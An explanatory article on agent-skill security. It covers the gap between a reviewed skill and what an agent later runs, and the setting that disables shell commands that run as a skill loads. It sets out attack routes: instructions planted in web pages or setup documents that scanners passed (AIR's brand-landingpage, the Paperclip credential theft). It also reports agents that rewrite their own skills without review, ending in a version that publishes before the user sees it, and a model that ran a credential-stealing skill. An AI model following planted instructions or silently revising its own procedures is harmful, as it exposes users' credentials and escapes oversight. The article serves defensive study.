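# Verifying agent skills whose content is written or loaded at runtime

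## What an agent skill contains and what a reviewer sees of it

An agent skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. An agent here is a large language model that can use tools to read and write files, run commands and, in many set-ups, reach the internet. A skill gives the agent know-how without retraining, such as a company's procedure for expense claims or the steps for filling in a PDF form. The agent acts on these instructions with its user's permissions, so anyone who installs a stranger's skill has good reason to check it first. A reviewer can read the folder, but it does not always contain everything that the agent will later read or run.

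Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format on October 16, 2025, in the post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and released it as an open standard on December 18. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now maintains the standard, and that several dozen agent products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Community marketplaces carry hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major marketplaces require no security review before publication.

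Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. A plugin came with a machine-readable list of the requests the model could make, its code ran on its provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed it before listing it. A skill has no such list, and its instructions are written in prose. Its scripts run wherever the agent runs, which may be the user's laptop.

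### The files in the folder

The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md. It has a short header in YAML, a plain-text notation for named fields, followed by a body in Markdown, which is text with light formatting marks. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires two header fields: a name of at most 64 characters, and a description of at most 1,024 characters that should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The optional fields are a license, a note on compatibility, free-form metadata, and "allowed-tools", a list of tools that the author wants the agent to use without asking. The body has no prescribed format. By convention, authors put executable code in a subfolder called "scripts", further documentation in "references", and templates or data in "assets", but a skill may contain any files.

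Simon Willison (2025) called the skill format a "deliciously tiny specification" and also found it heavily under-specified. For a reviewer, the most important thing missing is a contract between header and body. Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks whether the body stays within the purpose declared in the description. The format also does not separate the author's instructions from the data that the agent picks up while following them. Database software can keep a query separate from the values that go into it, so that a value never runs as a command. With a skill, instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of natural-language text.

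### How an agent loads a skill

A language model works from a context window, the limited amount of text that it can take into account at once. The unit of length is the token, a word or piece of a word. An agent with fifty skills would waste much of its window if it loaded them all in full, so it loads them in stages, a design that Anthropic calls progressive disclosure:

1. At startup, the agent software places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. This costs about 100 tokens per skill.
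2. When a request comes in, the model compares it with the descriptions. If one fits, the agent reads the whole body of that SKILL.md into context. The specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens for it.
3. The agent opens other files in the folder only when the instructions point to them and the task requires them.

In a worked example from Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the reference page for the format, a user asks for a summary of a PDF. Claude reads the PDF skill's SKILL.md but does not open a second file, a guide to filling in forms, because the task involves no form. A request to fill in a form would load that file too. The same skill can therefore load different text for different requests, and a reviewer who tries one typical request has tested only part of the folder. The header deserves as close a reading as the body because it contains the description, which reaches the model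 in every session, even if the skill is never used.

Scripts follow a different path from reference files. The agent runs a script with a shell command and receives only what the script prints. The source code normally never enters the context window. Anthropic designed it this way for sensible reasons: running existing code costs far fewer tokens than having the model reason through the same steps, and the results are repeatable. But it means that the agent does not act as a second reviewer. If a formatting script prints "12 entries formatted" and has also copied a file somewhere else, the model has only the message to go on. (An agent can of course open a script as text if someone asks it to. The usual procedure just doesn't include that step.)

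### What installation grants

A user who installs a skill approves, at most, its description and its files as they were that day. The user has in mind the actions that the skill declares in its header, but the specification lets the skill's instructions use any action open to the agent. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. The approval also carries over to later sessions and covers harmless and irreversible actions alike. Most importantly for verification, it still holds after the content changes, because the trust attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its files.

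Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the user's own machine, for example, has permission rules that allow or deny a skill by name, such as "Skill(commit)" in Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. The program also watches the skill folders, so an edited SKILL.md takes effect within the running session. Skills that a user has enabled in an online Claude account update automatically too. The program checks for new versions about every ten minutes during active work, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. These updates are convenient for an author who is improving a skill, but Li and colleagues observe that the framework has no mechanism to notify the user that approved content has changed.

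Their account describes the specification, and particular products can be stricter. Claude Code still checks tool use against the user's permission settings and asks for approval where those settings require it. How much A contains also varies. Through Anthropic's programming interface (API), a skill runs in a container without network access. In Claude Code, it has the same network access as any other program on the computer, unless the user turns on an isolation mode. The consent gap is therefore much wider for some users than for others.

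In Claude Code, the "allowed-tools" field pre-approves the listed tools for the turn in which someone invokes the skill. Despite its name, it doesn't restrict the skill to those tools, and every other tool remains callable under the usual settings. The "disallowed-tools" field does remove tools, but it is Claude Code's own addition and not part of the standard. Claude Code also ignores any header field it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so a restriction with a misspelled name has no effect.

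Products also differ in whether they read "allowed-tools", which is why the specification marks the field as experimental. Li and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, which applied the field, and Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building other agents, which did not. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK* warned developers that the field had no effect there. By November Anthropic had changed the documentation, and the SDK now uses the field for pre-approval. For skills inside a project folder, the August documentation made pre-approval conditional on the user accepting a trust dialog for the folder. In October it described the field as taking effect even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user had never trusted, though organisations can switch it off. A reviewer who understood the field correctly in May could therefore have been wrong about it by autumn, even if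 the skill had not changed.

### The release-notes skill

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. Suppose a software team installs a skill that drafts release notes, the summary of changes that accompanies a new version of a program. The folder holds a formatting script and this SKILL.md:

```markdown
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from recent code changes. Use when
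  the user asks for release notes or a changelog.
allowed-tools: Bash(git log *) Bash(python3 *)
---

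## Recent changes

!`git log --oneline -n 50`

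## Instructions

1. Read the style guide at <web address> and follow it.
2. Sort the changes above into new features, fixes and other changes.
3. Save the draft as notes.md, then run
   `python3 scripts/format_notes.py notes.md`.
4. Show the user the formatted notes.
```

The line with the exclamation mark uses dynamic context injection, a Claude Code feature that runs a command and pastes its output into the instructions before the model reads them. Here the command lists the fifty most recent code changes.

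A careful reviewer would immediately object that the header pre-approves "python3" followed by anything, which covers every Python command and not only the formatting script. The author can fix this by naming the script. The rest of the file looks harmless and may well be on the day of review, but a good part of what the agent will eventually work from is not in it.

| Part of the skill | What the reviewer has | What is still undetermined |
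|---|---|---|
| Header | The name, the description and the requested pre-approvals | Which requests will trigger the skill, and how the user's product treats "allowed-tools" |
| Recent changes | A command | The command's output, which will include change descriptions that nobody has written yet |
| Style guide | A web address, and the page as it reads today | The page's text on the day of use |
| Formatting script | The source code | Its input, the software libraries on the user's machine, and whether the file is still the same one |
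| Numbered steps | The wording | What the agent does with that wording for a particular request |

Some gaps in the right-hand column are more worrying than others. The list of code changes has to vary for a release-notes skill to be useful. The style guide is more worrying because step 1 has the agent *follow* whatever it finds there. Whoever controls that page can rewrite part of the skill's instructions after the review, even if the reviewer read the whole page.

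### The inspection–execution gap

The *inspection–execution gap* is the difference between the content that a reviewer or scanner examined and the content that the agent executes. The notation here is slightly simplified from *PyCache Trap* (2026). A reviewer examines V(S), some view of a skill S. Later, an agent carries out a task u under a configuration ρ and executes E(S, u, ρ). The gap occurs when trust based on V(S) authorises something in E(S, u, ρ) that the view neither describes nor validates.

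V depends only on the skill, while E also depends on two arguments that the reviewer does not control. The task u decides which files the agent opens. The configuration ρ covers the agent product, its version and its settings, and it can change E a great deal even when the SKILL.md is the same. In Claude Code, the release-notes skill above starts with a fresh list of code changes. Through the API, the injection line does not work and the agent cannot reach the style guide. If a terminal session gets the skill from the user's online account, Claude Code does not run the command, and the model normally receives the line as literal text.

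For executable code, *PyCache Trap* states a stricter condition. Let Recon(V(S)) be the set of programs that a scanner can derive from its view. A scanner is sound for a given S, u and ρ if its admitting the skill guarantees that

x ∈ Recon(V(S)),

where x is the program that the agent's machine actually selects and runs. If x lies outside that set, the scanner has approved a program that it never examined.

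An approval therefore describes the skill's folder on the day of review, and it is evidence about a later run only in two cases. In the first, what the reviewer saw *determines* what runs, as with a self-contained script that works offline from files nobody can alter. In the second, it *validates* what runs by setting a test that later content must pass. For example, a reviewer of the release-notes skill could record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the style guide and have the agent refuse any page that doesn't match.

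Even when a skill's content matches, a reviewer can't be sure how the skill will behave, because a language model interprets the instructions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports on 53 skills that scanners had unanimously rated clean, although their text documents a kind of action that the paper's permission control forbids. A live agent attempted such an action in 23 of them (43%) and did not act on the instruction in the other 30. Agents also took actions that appear nowhere in the skill's text. The 43% comes from one agent over four turns of conversation, so another model could produce quite a different figure. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who read the files perfectly would still have to account for u and ρ.

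Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report on a campaign that came to light in February 2026, counts at least 1,184 malicious skill packages, uploaded from 12 author accounts, in the history of a single marketplace, ClawHub. Attackers wrote these packages to be malicious from the start rather than taking over existing skills. In the samples the report describes, the harmful links, commands or code were in the uploaded files, where an inspection could have found them. The campaign is therefore a strong argument for inspecting skills, but weaker evidence about the inspection–execution gap, which concerns skills that would pass inspection.

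Scanners do most of the inspection at this scale. They examine a skill, usually before installation, and return findings or a verdict. Static analysis examines the files without running them, so it works on V(S) alone in the notation above. Dynamic analysis runs the skill, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach), and records what it does. This captures a real execution, but the tester chooses the task and configuration, which may differ from the user's.

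Recall is the share of malicious skills that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. Judging a detector requires both. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, and scans them with a detector that has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The detector catches 18 of the malicious skills but also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Someone then has to review all 67 flagged skills, nearly three in four of which are harmless.

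Measuring recall also requires a collection of skills already known to be harmful or harmless. Whether the release-notes skill is harmful could depend on what the style guide contains next month, so no label given today would settle it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* acknowledges the limits of its collection, for which nobody has published any scanner's recall. The paper rates a skill clean if no scanner flagged it, and does not treat that rating as proof that the skill is harmless.

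## Content that is fetched or assembled when the skill loads

The style guide is the easiest external content to spot in the release-notes skill because its address is in the file. Other content comes in through a command that runs as the skill loads, a new version of the skill, or a software package that one of its scripts needs. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) calls a skill a "progressively resolved capability". The specification expects scripts to document or resolve their own dependencies, and agents open reference files only on demand. A skill's full set of dependencies therefore may not exist yet when a user finds the skill, or even when the agent activates it.

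For each of these routes, a reviewer needs to know what content can come in and when, who controls it, and whether anyone could reconstruct it afterwards.

### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

The release-notes skill gets its list of recent changes by dynamic context injection. Anthropic explains the feature with a similar skill, which summarises a programmer's latest edits and points out risky ones. It relies on Git, the program that most software teams use to record successive versions of their code. The central lines are these:

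```markdown
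## Current changes

!`git diff HEAD`
```

The command prints the differences between the programmer's files and the last recorded version. Claude Code sends the text to the model only after the output has replaced the command. If the programmer has just raised a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the model reads something like this (shortened):

```markdown
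## Current changes

-timeout = 30
+timeout = 60
```

The command no longer appears in the text. This works well for its intended purpose, because the model starts with the programmer's edits and doesn't have to find them.

How much a reviewer should worry about the output depends on who can write to it. The output of `git diff HEAD` comes mostly from the user. Another example in the same documentation loads a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and its comments. On a public project, a stranger can write those comments. The release-notes skill falls in between, since its change descriptions come from people whose work the team has accepted. In all these cases, text worded as an instruction could influence what the agent does.

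A reviewer can find every injected command by reading SKILL.md, provided they know that the feature also accepts a block of several commands. Claude Code substitutes the commands' output once, over the original file, and inserts it as plain text, so a pull-request comment in that output cannot introduce another command of this kind. A command's effect may still depend on things outside the file, for instance if it runs a script.

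A model that recognises malicious instructions gives some protection against a skill that asks the agent to run a harmful command, but none against an injected command, because the model never issues it. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes a test of this using a skill already in circulation, which posed as a leaderboard for Claude Code users and collected a login credential from them. The researchers redirected the skill's upload to their own server and ran it with the model Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the attempted theft and refused. They then moved the sensitive step into injected commands. Claude Code ran these commands, and the model refused to execute the skill only after reading their output.

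The modified skill also requested pre-approval for all shell commands, so the test doesn't settle what would happen under stricter permission settings. But the order of events doesn't rest on the test, since Anthropic documents it. A refusal can stop the later steps of such a skill and cannot undo the first one, and a user who reads the refusal may well conclude that nothing has happened. (A newer model ran the credential-stealing skill without objecting, so even the refusal is not something to count on.)

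The conversation records a command's output but not the command itself, so a command that prints nothing leaves no trace there. To find out what ran, an investigator needs the skill file as it was when the skill loaded, along with logs of the machine's processes and network connections. Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells this kind of monitoring, recommends collecting these logs while agents work.

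An organisation can also turn the feature off. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, the setting `disableSkillShellExecution` makes Claude Code replace each injected command with a notice that policy has disabled it. The setting applies to skills and custom commands from a user's personal folder, a project, a plugin or an additional directory, but not to skills that are bundled with Claude Code or that an organisation distributes centrally. It is most useful in the centrally managed settings, which individual users cannot override.

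The setting applies only to the injection step. With it on, the release-notes skill would show the model a notice in place of the list of changes. The model could then run `git log` itself, as an ordinary tool call under the user's permission rules. This would be slightly slower, but the model would have read the instructions before any command ran.

The setting's coverage of many locations matters because a developer can acquire skills without installing any. Claude Code loads the skills in a project's folder once the developer has trusted the project, and it loads skills from subfolders when it works in them. Someone who downloads a repository (a project's folder with its recorded history) may therefore receive skills along with the code, and a check of the personal skills folder would miss them. Shared names can also mislead a reviewer. If a personal skill and a project skill have the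 same name, Claude Code uses the personal one, and an organisation-wide skill overrides both. A team could carefully review the release-notes skill in its repository while one member's laptop runs an older skill with the same name.

### Instructions at an outside address

Step 1 of the release-notes skill sends the agent to a web page, and months can pass between review and use. If the page changes in that time, the skill's files stay the same, so a scanner that rechecks the folder won't detect the change.

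In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment on this weakness. According to The Hacker News, AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to create a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. For setup, it sent the agent to documentation at an address that contained the product's name but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR tested the skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the skills.sh registry, and all of them marked it safe.

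AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, and it was accepted within days. An Instagram advertisement brought it to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. Based on these messages, AIR counted roughly 26,000 agents reached, some of them on corporate accounts.

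That number comes from AIR, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* also treats as unconfirmed the detail about corporate accounts and AIR's statement that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was launching a managed marketplace for skills at the time and promoted it at the end of its report. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* said the experiment had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", but the experiment as reported supports only the claim that a script ran and returned an email address. What else the script could have done would have depended on each agent's permissions.

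Others have been able to check the skill itself. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the file still on GitHub three months later, along with the record of its submission and review. The file contained no malicious line, and the only thing wrong was the address it gave for outside documentation. It told the agent to treat that documentation as authoritative and to handle the installation without bothering the user. Hoppe observes that a competent author might write the same instructions for any new software kit.

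One registry audit also survives, for a skill with the same name and address. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated April 23, rates the skill safe. It lists the link as an external download, calls the address "the vendor's domain" and describes the installation as a standard procedure. The timing of the review explains only part of the failure. Even if the page was harmless in April, the address already didn't belong to Google, and comparing it with Google's real address would have shown this. Checking who owns each address is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't protect against a rightful owner who later changes the page.

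The weakness itself is undisputed. The scanners AIR named judge only the submitted package. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's own documentation warns about skills that fetch content from outside addresses, because that content can change after someone has vetted the skill. Three weeks before AIR's report, another security firm, Trail of Bits, also got past several of the same scanners.

The security company PromptArmor analysed 1,046,413 unique skills from leading marketplaces and found that 52.1% (about 545,000) include an external package or web address. This is a vendor's figure, and it counts packages and addresses together. The addresses also range from setup guides the agent must follow to links it has no reason to open. The share of skills that take *instructions* from an outside page is presumably much smaller, though still large enough that a marketplace could hardly ban outside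 addresses without losing many useful skills.

A skill's author doesn't always control the addresses in it either. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub containing placeholder addresses that redirected visitors to scams. The redirects, which Manifold observed on macOS, were cloaked, so some visitors landed on the scam while others saw something harmless. A scanner that opens every link may therefore miss these scams, because a scanner on a server may receive a different page from the one that an agent receives on a user's laptop.

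A changed page also leaves little evidence. The skill's repository shows no edit, and the page's owner may restore the old version before anyone investigates. The team behind the release-notes skill would have to rely on a session record that includes the fetched text, if anyone kept one.

### New versions of a skill

The files in the folder can change too, and a new version inherits the approval the user gave the old one. Li and colleagues add that a skill never has to declare which resources it needs. This makes a bad update harder to notice. If version 2 of a formatting skill starts to contact a server, the agent software has no declared limit in the skill's header to check the update against. For the same reason, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough for the skill.

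A skill's files can also change after a marketplace lists it. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of 238,180 distinct skills from several marketplaces, found that GitHub hosts most of them and that the marketplaces mainly help users find them. If a repository's owner changes a skill, the new content can appear behind the same listing. Some listings in the study had broken links because the repository's structure had changed. The study also demonstrated that outsiders could take over skills listed in two of the marketplaces. AIR, again by its own count, reports 925 such takeovers of skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

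In July 2026 an attacker used the delay between listing and change to steal credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign almost day by day:

- **July 2:** The attacker registered a look-alike web address for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire public repository, including its skills.
- **July 5:** The registry skills.sh first showed installations of the copied skills. The skill files were still identical to the originals.
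- **July 6:** The attacker added malicious code to the program surrounding the skills but left the skill documents clean.
- **July 11:** A new setup document appeared in seven places in the repository. It told agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. On the same day, the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list.
- **August 2:** After a report from Zenity Labs, GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, removed the repositories and listings within 12 hours.

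The skill files matched the originals on July 5, but a comparison made that day would have been out of date by July 11. Checking who had published the files could have been more useful, because the publisher was an impostor from the first day. Re-reading only the main files after July 11 would not have helped much, because they described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in the setup document, which an agent opens only when Paperclip needs installing.

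By August 2, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installations for these skills. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were. The registry counts installations rather than people, and the total combines several skills that refer to one another and have shared a repository. Some installations date from before July 11, when the skill files were still harmless, and those users would have received the new instructions only through an update. Even with the malicious version installed, the setup document put a user at risk only if an agent opened and followed it. The number of thefts could therefore be far below 1.7 million, though the targeted programmers often hold keys to their employers' systems as well as their own.

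The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Observers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after the change, until Zenity Labs analyzed a large batch of skills while preparing a conference talk. Two packages are a small sample, but one plausible reason for the large difference is that the packages contained the credential-stealing code, which malware detectors are designed to find, while the skills contained only a written instruction to fetch it.

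Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to delete those themselves. Copied instructions may also survive in other repositories and on sites that republish skills. In one respect, though, the campaign was easier to investigate than a swapped web page. Git had recorded the date of each edit, and the Internet Archive had snapshots of the trending list, so Zenity Labs could identify the day the skills became malicious.

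### Packages that a script needs

A skill whose files never change can still run different code over time if its scripts use packages, which are shared software libraries. If the formatting script in the release-notes skill uses a Markdown library and the author doesn't specify a version, the installer normally fetches the newest compatible one. A reviewer who tests the skill in June and a colleague who installs it in September may then run different code from identical skill folders. The library may need other libraries, whose versions can vary in the same way. Packages can also run code while they install, and on July 30 the Paperclip attacker added a trigger that runs during installation.

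According to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), tools for managing skills can install, update and remove a skill, but they lack systematic ways to manage its dependencies or warn users about vulnerable ones. The paper suggests that registries should require a list with the source and version of each dependency, separated into other skills, packages and outside services. For the release-notes skill, the list would name the Markdown library as a package and could name the style guide's site as a service, so a reviewer would at least know where to look. The content could still change unless pinning also enforced the listed versions.

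TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names it believes attackers had reserved for later use. A reviewer who looked up one of these names would find no malicious code because the package is still empty.

### The release-notes skill at review, installation and run

The table sorts the parts of the release-notes skill by when their content is fixed. An update repeats the installation stage, usually without a new review.

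| Moment | What becomes definite | Who controls it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | The wording of SKILL.md, including the `git log` command and the style guide's address; the source code of the formatting script | The skill's author | The reviewed copy and the repository's history |
| Installation | The version of the skill that arrives; the versions of any libraries that the script needs | The publishers of the skill and of the libraries | The installed files, until someone updates or deletes them |
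| Each run | The list of recent changes; the text of the style guide; the draft that the script formats | Contributors to the code; the owner of the web page; the user and the model | The session record, if it includes the fetched text; the code's own Git history |

The first row describes what runs only as long as the installed files match the reviewed ones, and an agent that is allowed to edit its own skills can break that match on its own. The team could move the style guide up to the first row by saving a copy in the skill's folder. Someone would then have to update the copy by hand whenever the guide changes, which is probably little work for a style guide. The list of recent changes has to stay in the last row.

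## Skills that agents write and revise themselves

Some agents write skills as well as follow them. An agent that works out how to publish a team's software by trial and error can save the steps that worked in a SKILL.md file and reuse them next time. It can also correct a skill that turns out to be wrong. This saves the user work, but later sessions may then use instructions that no person has read.

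### From a finished task to a stored skill

Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveys 124 papers on skills that change over time, 103 of them from 2026. The systems differ a good deal, but most follow a loop like this one:

1. The agent software keeps a record of a task, with the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results.
2. A model reads the record, extracts a procedure that seems worth repeating, and drafts a new skill or an edit to an existing one.
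3. A check decides whether the draft may enter the library, the collection of skills that the agent can load.
4. The software stores the accepted version.
5. In a later session the agent finds the skill by its description and follows it. This produces a new record, and the loop can start again.

The evidence in step 1 can be an error message or a comparison of several attempts. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can also be a user's taste in wording. A defender has the most influence at step 3, and some products do almost nothing there.

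The loop adds another cause of the inspection–execution gap. The task u or the configuration ρ may already differ between review and execution, and now the agent itself also changes the skill S. For example, a reviewer examines V(S₁), and some weeks later the agent executes E(S₅, u, ρ).

### What four products let the agent change

Hermes Agent, made by the company Nous Research, gives the agent the most freedom. By default it writes skills without asking, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*, and it can create, patch, rewrite and delete them. A background review also searches recent work for lessons. Nous Research's *Curator* says this review may edit skills that the user wrote or installed from a marketplace, even those the user has "pinned". In Hermes, pinning a skill only protects it from deletion, whereas in security it means approving one exact version by its hash.

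Hermes's update command skips an installed skill once the review has edited it. This protects the agent's improvements but also blocks security fixes from the original author until the user forces the update.

OpenClaw, another general-purpose agent, has a narrower boundary. Its *Skill Workshop* documentation, from late November 2026, restricts the agent to "learned skills", the ones it wrote itself. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, is more cautious still. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature that reads past sessions once they have been idle for three hours, drafts skills from them, and puts the drafts in an inbox. Claude Code has a command that gets a project's program running from a clean environment and saves the steps that worked as a skill in the project's folder. Anthropic notes that other agents working on the project then follow those steps too.

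| Product | What the agent may change | When a change takes effect by default |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Nearly any skill, including installed ones | At once |
| OpenClaw | Only skills that the agent wrote | At once, with an undo button |
| Gemini CLI (feature off by default) | Drafts of new skills and of edits | After a person approves the draft |
| Claude Code (launch command) | A skill for starting one project's program | When the user runs the command |

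These defaults can change quickly. In *Skill Workshop*, the June 2026 blog post announcing the feature, OpenClaw promised that every draft would wait for review. It reasoned, sensibly, that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill affects all the work that follows. In July, OpenClaw's *Self-learning* still limited the background reviewer to proposals. OpenClaw's August release notes list the removal of "redundant" approval prompts by default.

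According to the unofficial guide ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, by early October the background review was editing skills directly, without saving earlier versions. A test release on October 15 removed proposals and added saved versions with undo. The November documentation has an optional draft mode again. Someone who chose OpenClaw in June for its review step and never changed the settings had probably lost that step by October.

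### Five revisions of the release-notes skill

Suppose the team runs the release-notes skill in a product that lets the agent edit installed skills. The author's original is version 0. A colleague reviews and approves the agent's first revision, version 1. The agent then makes four more revisions.

| Version | What prompted the edit | What changed | Text behind the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user complained that older changes were missing | The skill lists all changes since the last release instead of the latest fifty | The user's message |
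| 2 | The style guide's site was down | The agent keeps a copy of the guide in the skill's folder for such cases | The web page |
| 3 | The formatting script failed on an accented letter | The agent rewrote part of the script | An error message and a forum answer |
| 4 | A change description called updates to software libraries "not worth listing" | The skill leaves out library updates | A contributor's description |
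| 5 | The user twice replied "fine, publish it" | The skill publishes the notes first and shows them to the user afterwards | The user's messages |

The colleague who approved version 1 still knows the skill's name, its description and roughly how it sorts changes, but doesn't know what the script does now, that the agent publishes without asking, or that the folder contains a copy of a web page. That copy is part of the skill's runtime closure, which is the delivered files plus any the skill creates in the folder. If the header pre-approves the script by name, the approval also covers the rewritten script.

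The changes in versions 4 and 5 are worse together than separately. Leaving out library updates mattered little while the user read each draft and could notice a missing security fix. Publishing before review was reasonable as long as the notes were complete. Version 5 combines the two, so incomplete notes can reach customers before anyone has looked at them. A reviewer who read each edit separately might well have approved both. It therefore makes sense to compare a new version with the last one that a person fully reviewed, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

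Version 4 also lacks the usual starting points for an audit. A marketplace skill has a publisher whose identity a reviewer can check, and a release that can trigger a new scan. Hermes's older records don't even note who created a skill, and Nous Research calls authorship in those cases "genuinely unknowable".

The last column of the table is the most troubling for security. A contributor's passing remark became a standing rule because the agent read it during a task. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) both show that self-written skills can be corrupted through the agent's experiences, with harmful effects on later tasks. OpenClaw's July documentation describes one precaution, treating the session under review as untrusted evidence rather than as instructions. This is sensible, but it still relies on a model to tell the two apart.

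### A useful record of each change

Li's survey observes that ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, but not which task or test justified the edit. For version 4, a more useful record might look like this:

```yaml
skill: release-notes
version: 4
previous: <hash of version 3>
last_full_review: version 1
difference: step 2 now says "Leave out library updates"
triggering_task: draft the notes for release 2.8
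sources_read:
  - change description, outside contributor (untrusted)
tests:
  - formats a sample draft: passed
  - lists every change in a sample history: not run
approved_by: nobody
```

A reviewer could quickly question this edit, because an outsider's remark is weak support for a permanent rule and the only relevant test never ran.

Hermes's change ledger covers part of this. Each entry records who made the change (the background review, the agent during a conversation, or the user), the kind of change, the session where available, and a hash of every affected file before and after. Entries have no field for the sources behind an edit or for test results. A user can reverse a single entry. The ledger never blocks an edit, even if Hermes fails to write the entry.

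OpenClaw adds a one-line reason to each change. It keeps the ten newest versions of a skill and the 500 newest entries in an agent's change feed. These limits may be too low for a busy agent. *MerchantBench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online shop, used Hermes with eight models. The agents created skills in 17 of 24 runs, and two of the models reached 20 patches in a single run. Under OpenClaw's limit, such a run would lose the version that a person had reviewed about halfway through.

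### How change builds up

A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), gives a simple argument against auditing only once. Suppose each revision reduces an agent's compliance with safety rules by 1%, too little for any single check to detect. After 50 revisions, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 of the original compliance remains, a loss of about 40%. This loss is calculated, not measured, and the calculation assumes that every revision reduces compliance and that nothing restores it.

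*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents after every 20 steps of learning. Attack success rates rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. These agents reused stored experiences rather than skill files, so the comparison is inexact. If skills behave similarly, a team that audits every three months would find that most of the decline had already happened, so the first few revisions deserve the closest reading.

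The content of the experience also matters a great deal. In control runs by Mao and colleagues, agents that had learned only from harmless tasks caused harm in 1.5% of later tasks, compared with 13.1% when some of the earlier tasks were malicious. An agent that works only on a team's own material is therefore at much lower risk than one that constantly reads comments from strangers.

A test that checks only whether an agent solved its task can miss a change in how the agent works. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gave the Hermes agent tasks it had met before and compared it with a version that stored nothing. Hermes loaded a skill almost every time, and at the lowest effort setting it called its code tool 2.7 times per task instead of 15.4. Yet the stored skills had no measurable effect on how well it did.

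Long-term evidence is scarce. Ding and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2026 and found no benchmark that followed a skill through several rounds of feedback. A benchmark that Mao and colleagues released in August comes closer, with six updates to a skill library before the final test.

### TRUSS: using violations to guide revision

One response is to run each new version before storing it and use any failures to guide the next revision. *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027), released in August 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, describes a system with three components. A generator writes a skill from source material. A checker examines the skill's text and then runs the skill. A refiner rewrites the passages that caused problems, and the checker repeats all its checks on the revised skill.

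In the text check, a model compares the skill's claims with the source material and other evidence, and examines the whole folder against nine safety properties. The model can judge three of these from the files alone, including whether the skill uses only permitted data. Two depend entirely on the agent's behaviour, including whether its report of its results matches what it did. The other four require evidence from both the files and the agent's behaviour.

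A test agent then loads the skill in a sandbox with invented data. Commands have no network access, and web requests go to imitation services. A broker, a program between the agent and its tools, inspects every action before it takes effect. If an action breaks a rule, the broker blocks it and records a violation, so a harmful attempt counts even though it did no damage. The refiner receives the request, the broker's decision and the part of the skill that led to it.

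Formally, the aim is to find the skill S with the highest value of

F(S) − (λ/9) · [R₁(S) + … + R₉(S)],

where F(S) is the gain in task success over an agent with no skill, Rⱼ(S) is the probability that a run violates property j, and λ sets the weight of safety. On this formula alone, usefulness can outweigh a violation. With λ = 1, a skill that raises success by 10 percentage points and breaks one property in half its runs scores 0.10 − 0.5/9 ≈ 0.04, which beats having no skill. The rule for acceptance is stricter. TRUSS certifies a skill only when it has resolved every safety question that applies, and a skill that uses up its revision budget first stays uncertified.

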